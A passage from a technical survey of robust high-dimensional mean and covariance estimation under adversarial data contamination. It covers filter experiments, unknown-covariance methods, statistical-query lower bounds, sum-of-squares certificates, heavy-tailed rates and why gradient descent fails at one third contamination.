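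In the main test, 90% of the points came from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and a mean of 1 in every coordinate. The number of dimensions ranged from 100 to 400, with 1,000 points per dimension. Half of the noise points had random coordinates of 0 or 1. The other half were zero except in the first two coordinates, where the first was 0 or 12 and the second was −2 or 0. Most noise points are no further from the true mean than clean points are, so removing distant points doesn't help. The noise shifts the plain average by about 0.8 in 100 dimensions and 1.5 in 400, while the average of the clean points alone is off by about 0.03.

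The filter's error was almost identical to that of the clean average in every dimension tested. Error grew with the dimension for the plain average, simple pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC, which fits random subsamples. Lai and colleagues' dimension-halving algorithm came second to the filter, well ahead of these four.

This is good evidence that the filter avoids the factor √d, but the attack was easy to detect because, in 400 dimensions, the noise raises the variance along the diagonal to about 23 times its clean value. Diakonikolas and colleagues saw the same pattern with other noise distributions, but none of the noise they describe was designed to exploit the filter's thresholds, as a worst-case adversary's would be.

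They also tested a version of the filter that estimates the covariance by checking for excess fourth moments. The data had 5% noise, 10 to 100 dimensions and 200 points per dimension, the most that memory allowed. They rescaled the data so that the true covariance was the identity, measured the error, and subtracted the error of the clean sample. In the higher dimensions, this excess error was about 0.0001 for the filter and between 0.1 and 2 for Lai and colleagues' covariance method.

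The last test used real genetic data. A 2008 study by John Novembre and colleagues had shown that plotting the genomes of about 1,400 Europeans along their two directions of greatest variance produces something resembling a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of these data, rotated it at random and added noise points. Ordinary analysis and pruning then failed to recover the map, but filtering recovered most of it. Of the other methods they tried, only Lai and colleagues' gave a recognisable map, and it was somewhat more distorted. They judged the maps by eye because there was no correct answer to measure against.

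The filter also removed the data of some real people, mostly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset had only four people from Turkey, and a filter that uses only the points' positions cannot distinguish a small group of genuine outliers from contamination.

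## Unknown covariance: second-moment matrices and computational limits

The smallest errors in the last section, of order ε√log(1/ε), depend on the learner knowing the clean covariance, which it doesn't for most real datasets. If it knows only that the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, the filter still works, but its error guarantee weakens to order √ε.

No method that uses only variances can avoid this loss. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the clean variance along v is 0.5. An adversary who replaces a random 1% of the points with outliers 7.1 from the mean along v raises the variance to 1 and shifts the mean by 0.071. A learner who knows that the clean variance is 0.5 will detect the change, but one who has to accept any variance up to 1 will not. The resulting error of 0.071 is more than three times ε√log(1/ε), which is 0.021 here.

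*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* quantifies how well the learner must know the clean covariance Σ. Suppose the learner subtracts a guess Σ̂ from the observed covariance and looks for the largest eigenvalue of the difference. If τ is the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ̂ − Σ, the wrong guess adds an error of order √(ετ). A guess that is off by the same amount in every direction has τ = 0 and adds no error, so a learner who knows that the variance is equal in all directions doesn't need its value. For √(ετ) to stay below ε√log(1/ε), τ must be at most ε log(1/ε), or 0.046 at ε = 0.01.

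With unlimited computing time, not knowing the covariance of Gaussian data would barely increase the estimation error. The Tukey median achieves error of order ε without using the covariance, so the difficulty arises only for fast algorithms.

### The covariance as a mean

Diakonikolas and Kane describe how to estimate the covariance from corrupted data. The learner first removes the unknown mean by pairing up the points and subtracting one point in each pair from the other. The clean differences then have mean 0 and covariance 2Σ. Each outlier corrupts only one difference, so at most a fraction 2ε of the differences are bad. From here on, we assume the clean data have mean 0.

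The covariance is then the mean of the matrix Y = xxᵀ. Flattened, Y is a vector with d² coordinates, so estimating Σ becomes a robust mean estimation problem in d² dimensions. A direction in this space is a symmetric matrix A whose squared entries sum to 1, and the component of Y along A is xᵀAx. For example, if A = vvᵀ, this component is (v·x)².

Stability now has to hold for the points Y. For every A, every large subset must have nearly the right average and variance of xᵀAx. The variance condition involves the fourth moments of x, because xᵀAx is quadratic in x.

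This looks circular. The filter needs some knowledge of the covariance of Y, and a learner who doesn't know the second moments of the data is unlikely to know the fourth. Gaussian data are an exception because Σ determines all their higher moments. For a Gaussian,

variance of xᵀAx = 2 · ‖Σ^(1/2) A Σ^(1/2)‖_F²,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In one dimension this reduces to the fact that x² has variance 2σ⁴. Any upper bound on Σ therefore gives an upper bound on the covariance of Y, and that is all the filter for bounded-covariance data needs.

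Other distributions can be much worse, even if their tails are light. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) mentions an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at 0, with variances 0.5 and 1.5 in every direction. The mixture is sub-Gaussian and its covariance is the identity. But the squared length of a point is close to either 0.5d or 1.5d, so the variance of Y along the direction A = I/√d is about d/4. At d = 10,000 that is 2,500, compared with 2 for a Gaussian with the same covariance. A filter on Y could then err by order √(2,500ε), or 5 at ε = 0.01. The method achieves error of order √ε for non-Gaussian distributions only when the covariance suitably bounds the fourth moments.

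### Refining the estimate and whitening

The learner needs a first upper bound on Σ. Twice the sample covariance works, even with corrupted data, because outliers can raise the sample covariance a lot but deleting a few clean points can't lower it much.

Call this bound Σ₀. The learner multiplies every point by Σ₀^(−1/2). This step is called whitening because it would give data with covariance Σ₀ variance 1 in every direction. The true variances are now at most 1, so Y has variance at most 2 in every direction, and the filter finds the mean of Y to within order √ε in Frobenius norm. Undoing the whitening gives an estimate of Σ whose error is at most of order √ε · Σ₀. The learner uses this estimate to get a better upper bound and repeats the process.

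The bounds improve quickly. Suppose the outliers make the sample variance in some direction 100 times too large, so that the first bound is 200 when the true value is 1. If the error in each round is a tenth of the current bound, the successive bounds are 200, 21, 3.1, 1.31 and 1.13, and they converge to about 1.11.

So far the learner has used only an upper bound on the covariance of Y. Once it knows Σ to within some small δ, it also knows the covariance of Y to within order δ. It can whiten the points Y as well and look for much smaller excesses. Two effects limit the new error. Stability with parameter δ′ allows the variance to be off by δ′²/ε, and the variance of Y is uncertain by order δ, so δ′ must be at least of order √(εδ). The tails of xᵀAx are also heavier than Gaussian, falling off only exponentially, which adds order ε log(1/ε). One round therefore turns an error of δ into an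 error of order

√(εδ) + ε log(1/ε).

At ε = 0.0001, with constant factors set to 1, the errors are 0.01, 0.0019, 0.0014 and 0.0013. In general they settle at order ε log(1/ε).

This is just accurate enough to estimate the mean. After whitening with the final estimate, the clean variance is within order ε log(1/ε) of 1 in every direction. Taking λ of that order in the certificate lemma makes the term √(ελ) of order ε√log(1/ε), the same as when the learner knows the covariance.

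Working with second-moment matrices takes more data and computing. For d = 10,000, each Y has 100 million entries, and a filter that wrote out the covariance matrix of Y would have to store 10¹⁶ numbers.

### Three measures of error

The error of a covariance estimate Σ̂ can mean several things. The relative spectral error is the smallest α for which

(1 − α)Σ̂ ≤ Σ ≤ (1 + α)Σ̂,

where A ≤ B means that vᵀAv ≤ vᵀBv for every v. It bounds the relative error of the variance in the worst direction. The Frobenius error is ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_F, which adds up squared errors over all the entries and depends on the units of the data. The Mahalanobis error is the Frobenius error after whitening with the true covariance,

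‖Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I‖_F.

For a mean estimate, the corresponding quantity is the length of Σ^(−1/2)(μ̂ − μ), which measures the error in each direction in units of the clean distribution's standard deviation in that direction.

In high dimension, the relative spectral error can be much smaller than the Mahalanobis error. If Σ̂ = 1.01Σ and d = 10,000, the relative spectral error is about 0.01, but the Mahalanobis error is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The variance in every direction is right to within 1%, yet the two Gaussians differ noticeably, because the small differences in 10,000 directions add up in the length of a sample. The total-variation distance between the Gaussians is at most a constant times the Mahalanobis error.

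For Gaussian data under strong contamination, the unavoidable Mahalanobis error is of order ε, and the method above achieves ε log(1/ε). It achieves the same order in relative spectral error, which is never much larger than the Mahalanobis error.

The sample sizes differ more. Without contamination, a relative spectral error of ε takes about d/ε² points, or a hundred million for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. A Mahalanobis error of ε takes about d²/ε², or a trillion. *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussians Mixtures* (2017) gives a simple estimator for clean data that achieves this by averaging products of differences between pairs of points. No estimator can achieve a small Mahalanobis error with fewer than order d² points, even without an adversary. Estimating only the mean, or the variance in each direction, should take far fewer.

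### Statistical queries and the last logarithm

These algorithms fall short of the information-theoretic limits in two ways. Their error has an extra logarithmic factor, and they need on the order of d² samples. Most of the evidence that fast algorithms cannot close these gaps comes from lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms.

The best-known class is the algorithms in the statistical-query model. Such an algorithm can query the average of any bounded function over the distribution and receives an answer correct to within a tolerance γ, but it never sees individual data points. Answering one query from data takes about 1/γ² points. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, point out that spectral methods, moment methods and local search all fit this model.

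In their lower bounds, the mean lies along a hidden direction v, so an algorithm has to find v to find the mean. Along v, the data follow an ε-corrupted version of a Gaussian with nonzero mean, and the corruption is chosen so that the first m moments match those of a standard Gaussian. In all perpendicular directions the data are standard Gaussian. The lowest-order moments that carry information about v are therefore those of order m + 1. There are d^(m+1) of them, and an algorithm that doesn't know v has to estimate essentially all of them. Trying random directions doesn't help, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to v and the data look Gaussian along it.

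The adversary can match more moments when the mean the algorithm has to detect is smaller. For a Gaussian with known identity covariance, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove that reaching error ε(log(1/ε))^(1/2−c), for a constant c between 0 and 1/2, requires either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or a tolerance of about d^(−(log(1/ε))^(c/2)), up to a constant factor in the exponent. No polynomial-time algorithm in the model can therefore do better than order ε√log(1/ε). They prove an analogous result for the covariance, where the limit is ε log(1/ε) in spectral norm even if all the variances lie between 1/2 and 2.

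The term "super-polynomial" here describes behavior at very small ε. For error of order ε, the lower bound on the exponent of d grows like (log(1/ε))^(1/4), which is only 1.9 at ε = 10⁻⁶. An algorithm from the same paper reaches this error with an exponent of order √log(1/ε). The improvement in error is also small, a factor of order √log(1/ε), which is 2.1 at ε = 0.01.

Both of these bounds assume that the adversary can delete clean points as well as add outliers. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the adversary can only add, the clean data along v have mean s and variance 1, and the whole sample must have mean 0 and average square 1. The outliers must then sit at an average of −s(1 − ε)/ε, so the average square is at least

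(1 − ε)(1 + s²) + (1 − ε)²s²/ε.

This is at most 1 only if s ≤ ε/√(1 − ε). Matching the first two moments already limits the shift to about ε. An adversary who can delete the most extreme clean points reduces the variance by about ε log(1/ε), and can then add outliers that restore the variance and shift the mean by about ε√log(1/ε).

Algorithms can exploit the difference, as the more elaborate filter for Gaussian data in the last section does. In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) prove that this filter's error is within a factor √2 of the best possible. If the covariance is also unknown, they still achieve error of order ε. The running time is then polynomial in d but quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, with an exponent of 1/ε that grows like a power of log(1/ε).

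### The d² barrier

The second gap is more serious. When the covariance is unknown, ε is constant, and the learner has far fewer than d² points, current evidence suggests that no fast algorithm can get the error below order √ε.

The hard case is a subtler version of the attack at the start of this section. *Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares* (2022) describes a one-dimensional Gaussian whose mean is a small multiple of √ε, but whose first three moments after corruption match those of a standard Gaussian. The learner doesn't know the clean variance, so that variance can be slightly below 1, and outliers can make up the difference. If most of the outliers are on one side and the rest are further out on the other, they can cancel both the mean and the third moment.

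When the first three moments match, the fourth is the first that can reveal the attack. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√d. The correlation between two distributions with different secret directions scales as the fourth power of this inner product, or about 1/d². A statistical query algorithm therefore needs a tolerance of about 1/d to tell them apart, which takes about d² points. The fourth-moment method for Gaussians uses about the same number of points, as a function of d, so no statistical query algorithm can improve on it much.

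Versions of this argument cover several problems. For covariance estimation, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that nearly d² points are necessary even to estimate the variances to within a factor of 2, although order d points would suffice without computational limits. When the mean has only k nonzero coordinates and the covariance is unknown, the lower bound becomes k⁴. For linear regression, where the learner estimates β from inputs x and labels y = β·x + noise, *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) proves a d² lower bound. The most recent bound, from *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* by Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), also depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest input variance to the smallest.

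| Statistical-query bound | What it assumes about the clean data | Error it concerns | Points a fast algorithm needs to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart) | Gaussian, ε at most c/log d; holds even if outliers are only added | A factor of 2 in some direction | d^(2−5c), for a constant c below 1/6 |
| Sparse mean (*Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares*) | Gaussian, k-sparse mean, unknown covariance at most the identity | A small multiple of √ε | About k⁴ |
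| Regression (*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*) | Gaussian inputs with unknown bounded covariance, noise variance at most 1 | Order √ε in β | Order d² |
| Regression (Adil and colleagues) | Gaussian inputs, εκ at most a constant | Order √(εκ) in the predictions | Order d² |

Adil and colleagues also give a near-linear time algorithm that reaches error √(εκ) with about d/ε⁴ points, which matches the lower bound in this setting. If εκ is large, they find evidence that a fast algorithm may need about ε²d² or dε²κ² points, whichever is fewer, to do much better than always guessing 0.

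This barrier applies when ε is a constant. In *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) showed how it changes as ε falls. To estimate a Gaussian covariance to within 10% in every direction, their algorithm needs about ε²d² + d points, up to a factor d^c for any chosen small constant c, and runs in time n^(O(1/c)). Earlier fast algorithms needed about εd² points. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, that is a reduction from 5 million points to about 260,000. At ε = 0.01, which is 1/√d, the term ε²d² is no larger than d, so contamination hardly raises the sample size.

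The same approach estimates the mean with error below √ε from fewer than d² points, as long as ε shrinks slowly with the dimension. If the error must be small relative to the clean data's standard deviation in every direction, about ε²d² points are also necessary for algorithms based on statistical queries or on low-degree polynomials of the data.

The key step is to certify something close to stability. Consider the quantity

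max over S and v of (1/n) · Σ (v·x)²,

where S is any set of εn points, v is any direction and the sum runs over S. It measures how much variance an adversary could remove by deleting εn clean points. For Gaussian data it is small, but an algorithm can't try every S. The older certificate uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the sum by √ε times the root of the average fourth power of v·x, which a computer can control once n is well above εd². The new one looks at the trace of a high power of the matrix Σ xxᵀ over S. This expands into products of inner products around closed loops of points, and the algorithm bounds the pieces separately by the eigenvalues of a family of larger matrices.

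Each of these lower bounds leaves out some algorithms. Diakonikolas and colleagues note an exception in the related problem of finding a sparse vector hidden in a random subspace. If the vector's nonzero entries are all +1 or −1, a method that finds short vectors in lattices succeeds where the low-degree evidence suggests that no fast algorithm should. Nobody has found a similar method for robust mean estimation, but the bounds don't exclude one.

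Statistical-query bounds also give no evidence of computational hardness in one natural case, where the learner knows only that some fixed higher moment is bounded. Hopkins and Li (2019) point out in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* that polynomially many queries are enough to reach the best possible error there. Processing the answers takes exponential time in every known implementation, but the statistical-query model doesn't count processing time. They instead based their evidence of hardness on the small-set expansion hypothesis, which holds that it is hard to tell whether a graph contains a small group of vertices with few edges leaving it.

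Under that hypothesis, the existing approach to beating √ε, certifying that the moments are bounded, cannot work for all such data, though this doesn't rule out other approaches. Assuming a stronger, nonstandard form of the hypothesis, Hopkins and Li show that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on √ε by a power of ε if the clean data are only resilient.

### Sum-of-squares certificates

Higher moments offer a way around the missing covariance for a learner with enough data. The earlier argument that a shifted mean inflates the variance extends to these moments. Outliers that shift the mean by s along v add at least

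ε · (s/ε)^m = s^m/ε^(m−1)

to the average m-th power of the deviation, for any even m. If the learner knows that this average is at most B^m for the clean data, and the corrupted data pass the same test, then s is at most B · ε^(1−1/m). The case m = 2 is the familiar √ε. With m = 4 it is ε^(3/4), and the learner has used only an upper bound.

In the attack at the start of this section, the outliers at distance 7.1 raise the variance to 1, which does not look suspicious. They also add about 26 to the average fourth power, which should be at most 3 for a Gaussian with variance at most 1.

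The obstacle is the search for the worst direction. For m = 2 it is the top eigenvector, but for m = 4 and above, finding the direction with the largest m-th moment is intractable for general data. A sum-of-squares certificate avoids the search. The data have certifiably bounded m-th moments if the polynomial

B^m · |v|^m − average of (v·(x − μ))^m

in the coordinates of v is a sum of squares of other polynomials. It is then obviously never negative, so the bound holds in every direction. A computer can look for such a certificate by solving a convex program of size d^(O(m)).

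For example, suppose the coordinates of x are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. In two dimensions the average of (v·x)⁴ is v₁⁴ + 6v₁²v₂² + v₂⁴. Subtracting this from 3|v|⁴ leaves 2v₁⁴ + 2v₂⁴, which is a sum of squares. The fourth moment is therefore at most 3 along every unit vector.

The estimator uses the earlier pigeonhole argument, with moment bounds in place of resilience. It searches for a candidate clean sample that agrees with the observed data at all but εn points and has certifiably bounded moments. Because every step of the argument has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof, a convex relaxation of the search gives the same error, of order B · ε^(1−1/m), in polynomial time for fixed m.

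This is useful only if the clean data have certificates with a small B. For years, researchers knew of such certificates only in special cases, such as data with independent coordinates, and many expected some sub-Gaussian distributions to have none. In *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions*, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that every sub-Gaussian distribution has certificates for all even m, with B at most a constant times √m. Before that, the best known fast algorithms for general sub-Gaussian data with unknown covariance had error √ε, no better than for data with only bounded covariance. The new guarantee is ε^(1−1/m), up to a factor that depends on m.

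Their proof shows that a certificate exists without constructing the squares. If no certificate existed, convex duality would give a "pseudo-expectation", a rule that assigns numbers to polynomials much as an average does, under which the m-th moment is too large. They rewrite the worst such violation as the maximum of a random process that is linear in the data points. By a theorem of Michel Talagrand, the maximum for sub-Gaussian data is at most a constant times the maximum for Gaussian data, for which certificates were already known.

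The argument uses bounds on moments of all orders. If the small-set expansion hypothesis holds, the argument can't extend to all distributions that behave like a Gaussian only up to some fixed moment. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (Storozhenko, 2026) cites a partial result by Hopkins and Tiegel (2026) that needs only a single bounded moment, but B then grows like d^(1/4 − 1/(2m)). For m = 4 and d = 10,000, that is a factor of about 3.

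Storozhenko's own theorem covers log-concave distributions, whose density is e^(−V) for a convex function V. They include Gaussian, exponential and Laplace distributions and the uniform distribution on any convex body, and their tails can be heavier than sub-Gaussian. Log-concave distributions with identity covariance have certificates with B at most a constant times m, which is the best possible growth. Earlier certificates for moments above the fourth had an extra factor of order (log d)^(1/4). The proof writes the distribution as an average of more sharply concentrated, sub-Gaussian pieces and applies the 2024 certificates to each.

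For log-concave data with any unknown covariance, this gives a Mahalanobis error of order m · ε^(1−1/m) for the mean and a relative spectral error of order m² · ε^(1−2/m) for the covariance. The algorithm needs (md/ε)^(C₀m) points, for some constant C₀, and time (nd)^(poly(m)). If the learner chooses m close to log(1/ε), the factor ε^(−1/m) is a constant and the error for the mean is of order ε log(1/ε). However, the exponent of d then grows with log(1/ε), so the sample size and running time are quasi-polynomial.

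These requirements are far too large to be practical. With m = 4, d = 10,000, ε = 0.001 and C₀ = 1, the formula gives a sample size of about 10³⁰ points. The theorem also requires m²ε^(1−2/m) to be below a constant smaller than 1/2, and no choice of m satisfies this once ε is above about 0.002.

Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence from statistical queries, low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares algorithms that efficient algorithms need d^(Ω(t)) points to reach an error of ε^(1−1/t) on general sub-Gaussian data. For Gaussian data, order d² points are enough for an error close to ε, because the covariance determines the fourth moments.

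### Covariances with known structure

A learner can use less data if it knows something about the structure of Σ. Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, assume that Σ belongs to a known set K of matrices that is star-shaped, meaning that K contains the line segment from some central matrix to each of its members. One example is a class of covariance matrices in which most entries are small.

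The result assumes Gaussian data, variances between two positive constants, and a known upper bound of 1/32 on ε. If the mean is unknown, taking differences of pairs of samples lowers this bound to 1/64. The estimator's Frobenius error is of order ε log(1/ε) or the sampling error δ*, whichever is larger, and no estimator can achieve an error of smaller order than the larger of ε and δ*. Both error bounds are capped at the diameter of K. The sampling error depends on how many well-separated matrices fit into a small ball within K. A small K contains few of them, so there are fewer candidates to distinguish.

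The estimator builds a tree of increasingly fine grids of candidate matrices and runs a tournament between candidates at each level. In high dimensions the number of candidates is usually extremely large, so the theorem describes what is statistically possible but does not give a fast algorithm.

*Robust dimension-free estimation of simple random tensors* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) gives an estimator that does not assume Gaussian data. It computes a trimmed mean of (u·x)² for every direction u, then searches for the matrix that best fits these means. If the p-th moments are bounded relative to the variance, for some p ≥ 4, the contamination adds a spectral error of order ε^(1−2/p). The number of points needed grows with the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction and can be far smaller than d. However, even an approximate version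 of the search has to check a number of directions that is exponential in d.

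## 2020 to 2026: heavy tails, sharper rates and the geometry of reweighting

Most of the guarantees so far hold with some fixed probability, such as 99%. That is enough for a single estimate, but a procedure that estimates thousands of means in a row needs every one of them to be right. For Gaussian data without outliers, this extra reliability costs almost nothing. When the variance is 1 in every direction, the sample mean is off by at most

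√(d/n) + √(2 log(1/δ)/n),

except with probability δ. (In this section δ is the probability of failure, and r is the stability parameter that earlier sections called δ.) For d = 10,000 and a hundred million points, the first term is 0.01. Allowing one failure in a million adds only 0.0005.

The error can be much larger under heavy tails. If the learner knows only that the covariance is at most the identity, Chebyshev's inequality limits the error to √(d/(δn)), which is 10 for the same numbers. Some distributions reach this limit. Suppose one point in 10¹⁴ lies at distance 10⁹ from μ in a random direction, and the rest equal μ. The covariance is then the identity. A sample of a hundred million contains such a distant point with probability one in a million, and that point moves the sample mean by 10.

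Splitting the data into about log(1/δ) parts and combining the separate estimates helps, but each estimate then uses fewer points, so the sampling error grows to order √(d log(1/δ)/n), or 0.037 here. The logarithm multiplies d instead of being added to it. Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson showed that a multivariate trimmed mean avoids this loss even under strong contamination, with error of order √ε + √(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n). Their estimator takes exponential time, and they asked whether a fast algorithm could achieve the same error.

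### Stable subsets with high probability

In *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, first posted in 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that most of a heavy-tailed sample is stable with high probability, which is all the existing algorithms need.

Scale the data so that the largest variance in any direction is 1. The effective rank R is then the total variance, which is at most d. Let ε′ be of order ε + log(1/δ)/n, and below a small constant. The full theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε′ of the clean sample is (2ε′, r)-stable, where r is of order

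√(R log R/n) + √ε + √(log(1/δ)/n).

The reliability comes from the definition of ε′, which lets the proof discard about log(1/δ) clean points in addition to the outliers. If a sample is expected to contain only a few extreme points, the chance that it contains s more than expected falls roughly like e^(−s), so a failure probability of one in a million requires discarding about 14 points. Discarding a fraction log(1/δ)/n of heavy-tailed data moves the mean by about √(log(1/δ)/n), which is the last term of r.

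The unmodified filter therefore achieves this rate. The only loss is the factor √log R in the first term, which is about 3 when R = 10,000.

A simple preprocessing step removes that factor. The learner divides the data at random into k buckets, averages each bucket, and runs the filter on the k averages. This is a form of the median-of-means method, which dates from the 1980s. If k is a large multiple of εn + log(1/δ), the outliers can spoil only a small fraction of the buckets. Each clean average has variance at most k/n. In units of √(k/n), Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that almost all the averages form a stable set with parameter of order √(R/k) + 1. Multiplying by √(k/n) gives

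√(R/n) + √(k/n),

and k/n is of order ε + log(1/δ)/n, so the result matches the trimmed mean. This was the first polynomial-time algorithm to do so under strong contamination.

The drawback is that a single outlier now spoils a whole bucket, so the error stays at order √ε even for Gaussian data. In *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, De Juan and Mazuelas (2025) worked out the error exactly for one variable, where the learner takes the median of the bucket averages. With m points per bucket, the outliers can spoil a fraction εm of the buckets. The averages have a spread of about 1/√m, so this shifts their median by about ε√m. Smaller buckets reduce this shift, but when the data are skewed, the median of a bucket average still differs from its mean by order 1/m.

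The two errors balance when m is about ε^(−2/3), which gives a total error of order ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.01 the buckets hold about 22 points and the error is 0.046, compared with 0.021 for the trimmed mean on sub-Gaussian data. De Juan and Mazuelas prove a lower bound of the same order for the median of means. Symmetric data have no skew to average away, so the error falls to order ε. For data with only a finite variance, the method's error is of order √ε, which is the best possible.

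Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved a sharper theorem for data with equal variance in every direction and bounded p-th moments, for p ≥ 4. It improves the error from √ε to ε^(1−1/p), but the sampling term has a factor of √log d, and the fourth moment multiplies the term in log(1/δ). The theorem does not cover data with only three bounded moments, for example. Bucketing does not help here, because it would bring back the √ε error.

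### One rate for every number of moments

*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, a 2026 paper by Roberto Oliveira, Zoraida Rico and Philip Thompson, closes these gaps. It proves stability with the rate

r = √(tr Σ/n) + ν₂ √(log(3/δ)/n) + inf ν_p ε^(1−1/p),

where the infimum is over all p ≥ 2 for which ν_p is finite. Here n is the number of points, ε is the fraction that the adversary may replace, and δ is the probability of failure. Σ is the clean covariance, and its trace, tr Σ, is the total variance over all d coordinates. The number ν_p measures the tails. It is the largest value, over unit vectors v, of

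(average of |v·(x − μ)|^p)^(1/p).

In particular, ν₂ is the largest standard deviation in any direction.

The first two terms are the usual error for clean Gaussian data. The third is the error added by contamination, where the infimum is taken over moments to give the best bound. With d = 10,000, Σ the identity, n = 100 million, ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ and the constant factors set to 1, the first term is √(10⁴/10⁸) = 0.01 and the second is √(14.9/10⁸) = 0.0004. Even if δ were 10⁻⁶⁰, the second term would be only 0.0012.

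For Gaussian data, the third term is 0.100 for p = 2, 0.042 for p = 4 and 0.031 for p = 10. Beyond p = 10, ν_p grows faster than ε^(1−1/p) shrinks. In general, the best p is about 2 log(1/ε), which makes the term of order ε√log(1/ε), the familiar rate for sub-Gaussian data.

| Clean data | Sampling | Confidence | Contamination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.031 (p = 10) | 0.042 |
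| Four moments, ν₄ = 2 | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.063 (p = 4) | 0.074 |
| Two moments only | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 0.100 (p = 2) | 0.110 |

If ν₄ were 4 instead of 2, the fourth-moment bound would be 0.126, and the infimum would be attained at p = 2.

The rate depends on the total variance rather than on d itself. If the variances along the axes were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000, the total variance would be only 9.8, and the sampling term would drop from 0.01 to 0.0003.

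### Counting and truncation

A single argument covers every p. It starts with a distance B and has two parts.

The first part counts the clean points that lie further than B from μ along a direction. If B is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−s), no direction has more than s such points. By Markov's inequality, the fraction of the distribution beyond B is at most (ν_p/B)^p, so B of order ν_p ε^(−1/p) keeps the count to about εn. For the Gaussian example, with p = 10, this B is about 3.1 standard deviations.

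The second part clips every projection v·(x − μ) to the range from −B to B. Clipped values are bounded, so their averages concentrate around their expected values in all directions at once. An adversary who replaces a fraction ε of the points can move a clipped average by at most 2Bε, and reweighting the data has a similarly small effect. Clipping also introduces a bias of its own, which is at most ν_p^p/B^(p−1). With the above choice of B, Bε and this bias both equal

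ν_p ε^(1−1/p),

which is the third term of the rate.

Clipping changes at most a small fraction of the points. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the amounts it removes can shift the mean by at most about √ε times the square root of the excess variance, which is the √(ελ) term in the certificate lemma.

For the algorithm to succeed, some weighting must also have little excess variance in every direction. In any one direction, dropping the furthest points is enough. A minimax argument, like the one Steinhardt and colleagues used to find a core of bounded variance, then produces one weighting that works for all directions. The paper also proves a lower bound that appears to be new. In every direction, the average square about μ under any allowed weighting of the corrupted data is at most order r²/ε below the clean variance.

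The distance B appears only in the proof, so the algorithm does not need p or ν_p as inputs, and the bound holds for whichever p is best. The learner still has to supply δ and an upper bound on ε, which determine how many points the weights may discard. This number is slightly more than εn + log(3/δ).

The constants in the proof are very large. In the Gaussian example, if the weights may discard twice as many points as there are outliers, B must be about 1,283 to satisfy the explicit condition, and the resulting error bound is more than 100 standard deviations. The theorem establishes how the error scales, but its bound is too large to be useful for a sample of this size.

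### Why one third?

Finding a good weighting is a non-convex problem, but gradient descent succeeds when ε is below one third. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) explain this bound in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients*.

Let s² be the largest variance of a weighting at which gradient descent has stopped, and let s*² be the smallest value that any allowed weighting can achieve. At a stopping point, moving weight towards the best weighting cannot lower the variance to first order. This means that, along the worst direction v, s² is at most the best weighting's average squared distance from the current mean. That average is at most s*² plus the squared gap between the two means. Since both weightings discard at most a fraction ε of the same data, they overlap enough to keep the gap below (s + s*)√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). Therefore

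s² − s*² ≤ (s + s*)² · ε/(1 − 2ε).

Dividing by s + s* and rearranging gives s(1 − 3ε) ≤ s*(1 − ε), so the variance at the stopping point is at most ((1 − ε)/(1 − 3ε))² times the minimum. Zhu and colleagues show that some datasets attain this ratio.

At ε = 1/3 the bound becomes infinite, and a three-point example shows why. Suppose the clean points are −1 and 0, and the adversary adds a point at 1,000. The learner may discard one point. If it keeps 0 and 1,000, its mean is 500. Both points are 500 away from the mean, but the discarded point −1 is 501 away, so moving a little weight to it would increase the variance. Gradient descent therefore stays at 500, although keeping −1 and 0 would reduce the variance from 250,000 to 0.25.

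The starting weights matter, however. With equal weights on all three points, the mean is 333, and the outlier is twice as far from it as either clean point, so a filter removes the outlier first. Zhu and colleagues prove that a filter with the right starting weights and step sizes tolerates any ε below 1/2, the highest fraction any reasonable estimator can tolerate. The filter's guarantee is worse than gradient descent's for small ε but better for ε near 1/3.

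| ε | Variance at any stopping point, relative to the minimum | Variance of the filter's output, relative to the clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at most 1.04 | at most 2.06 |
| 0.1 | at most 1.65 | at most 2.81 |
| 0.2 | at most 4 | at most 4.44 |
| 0.3 | at most 49 | at most 8.75 |
| 0.4 | no bound | at most 30 |

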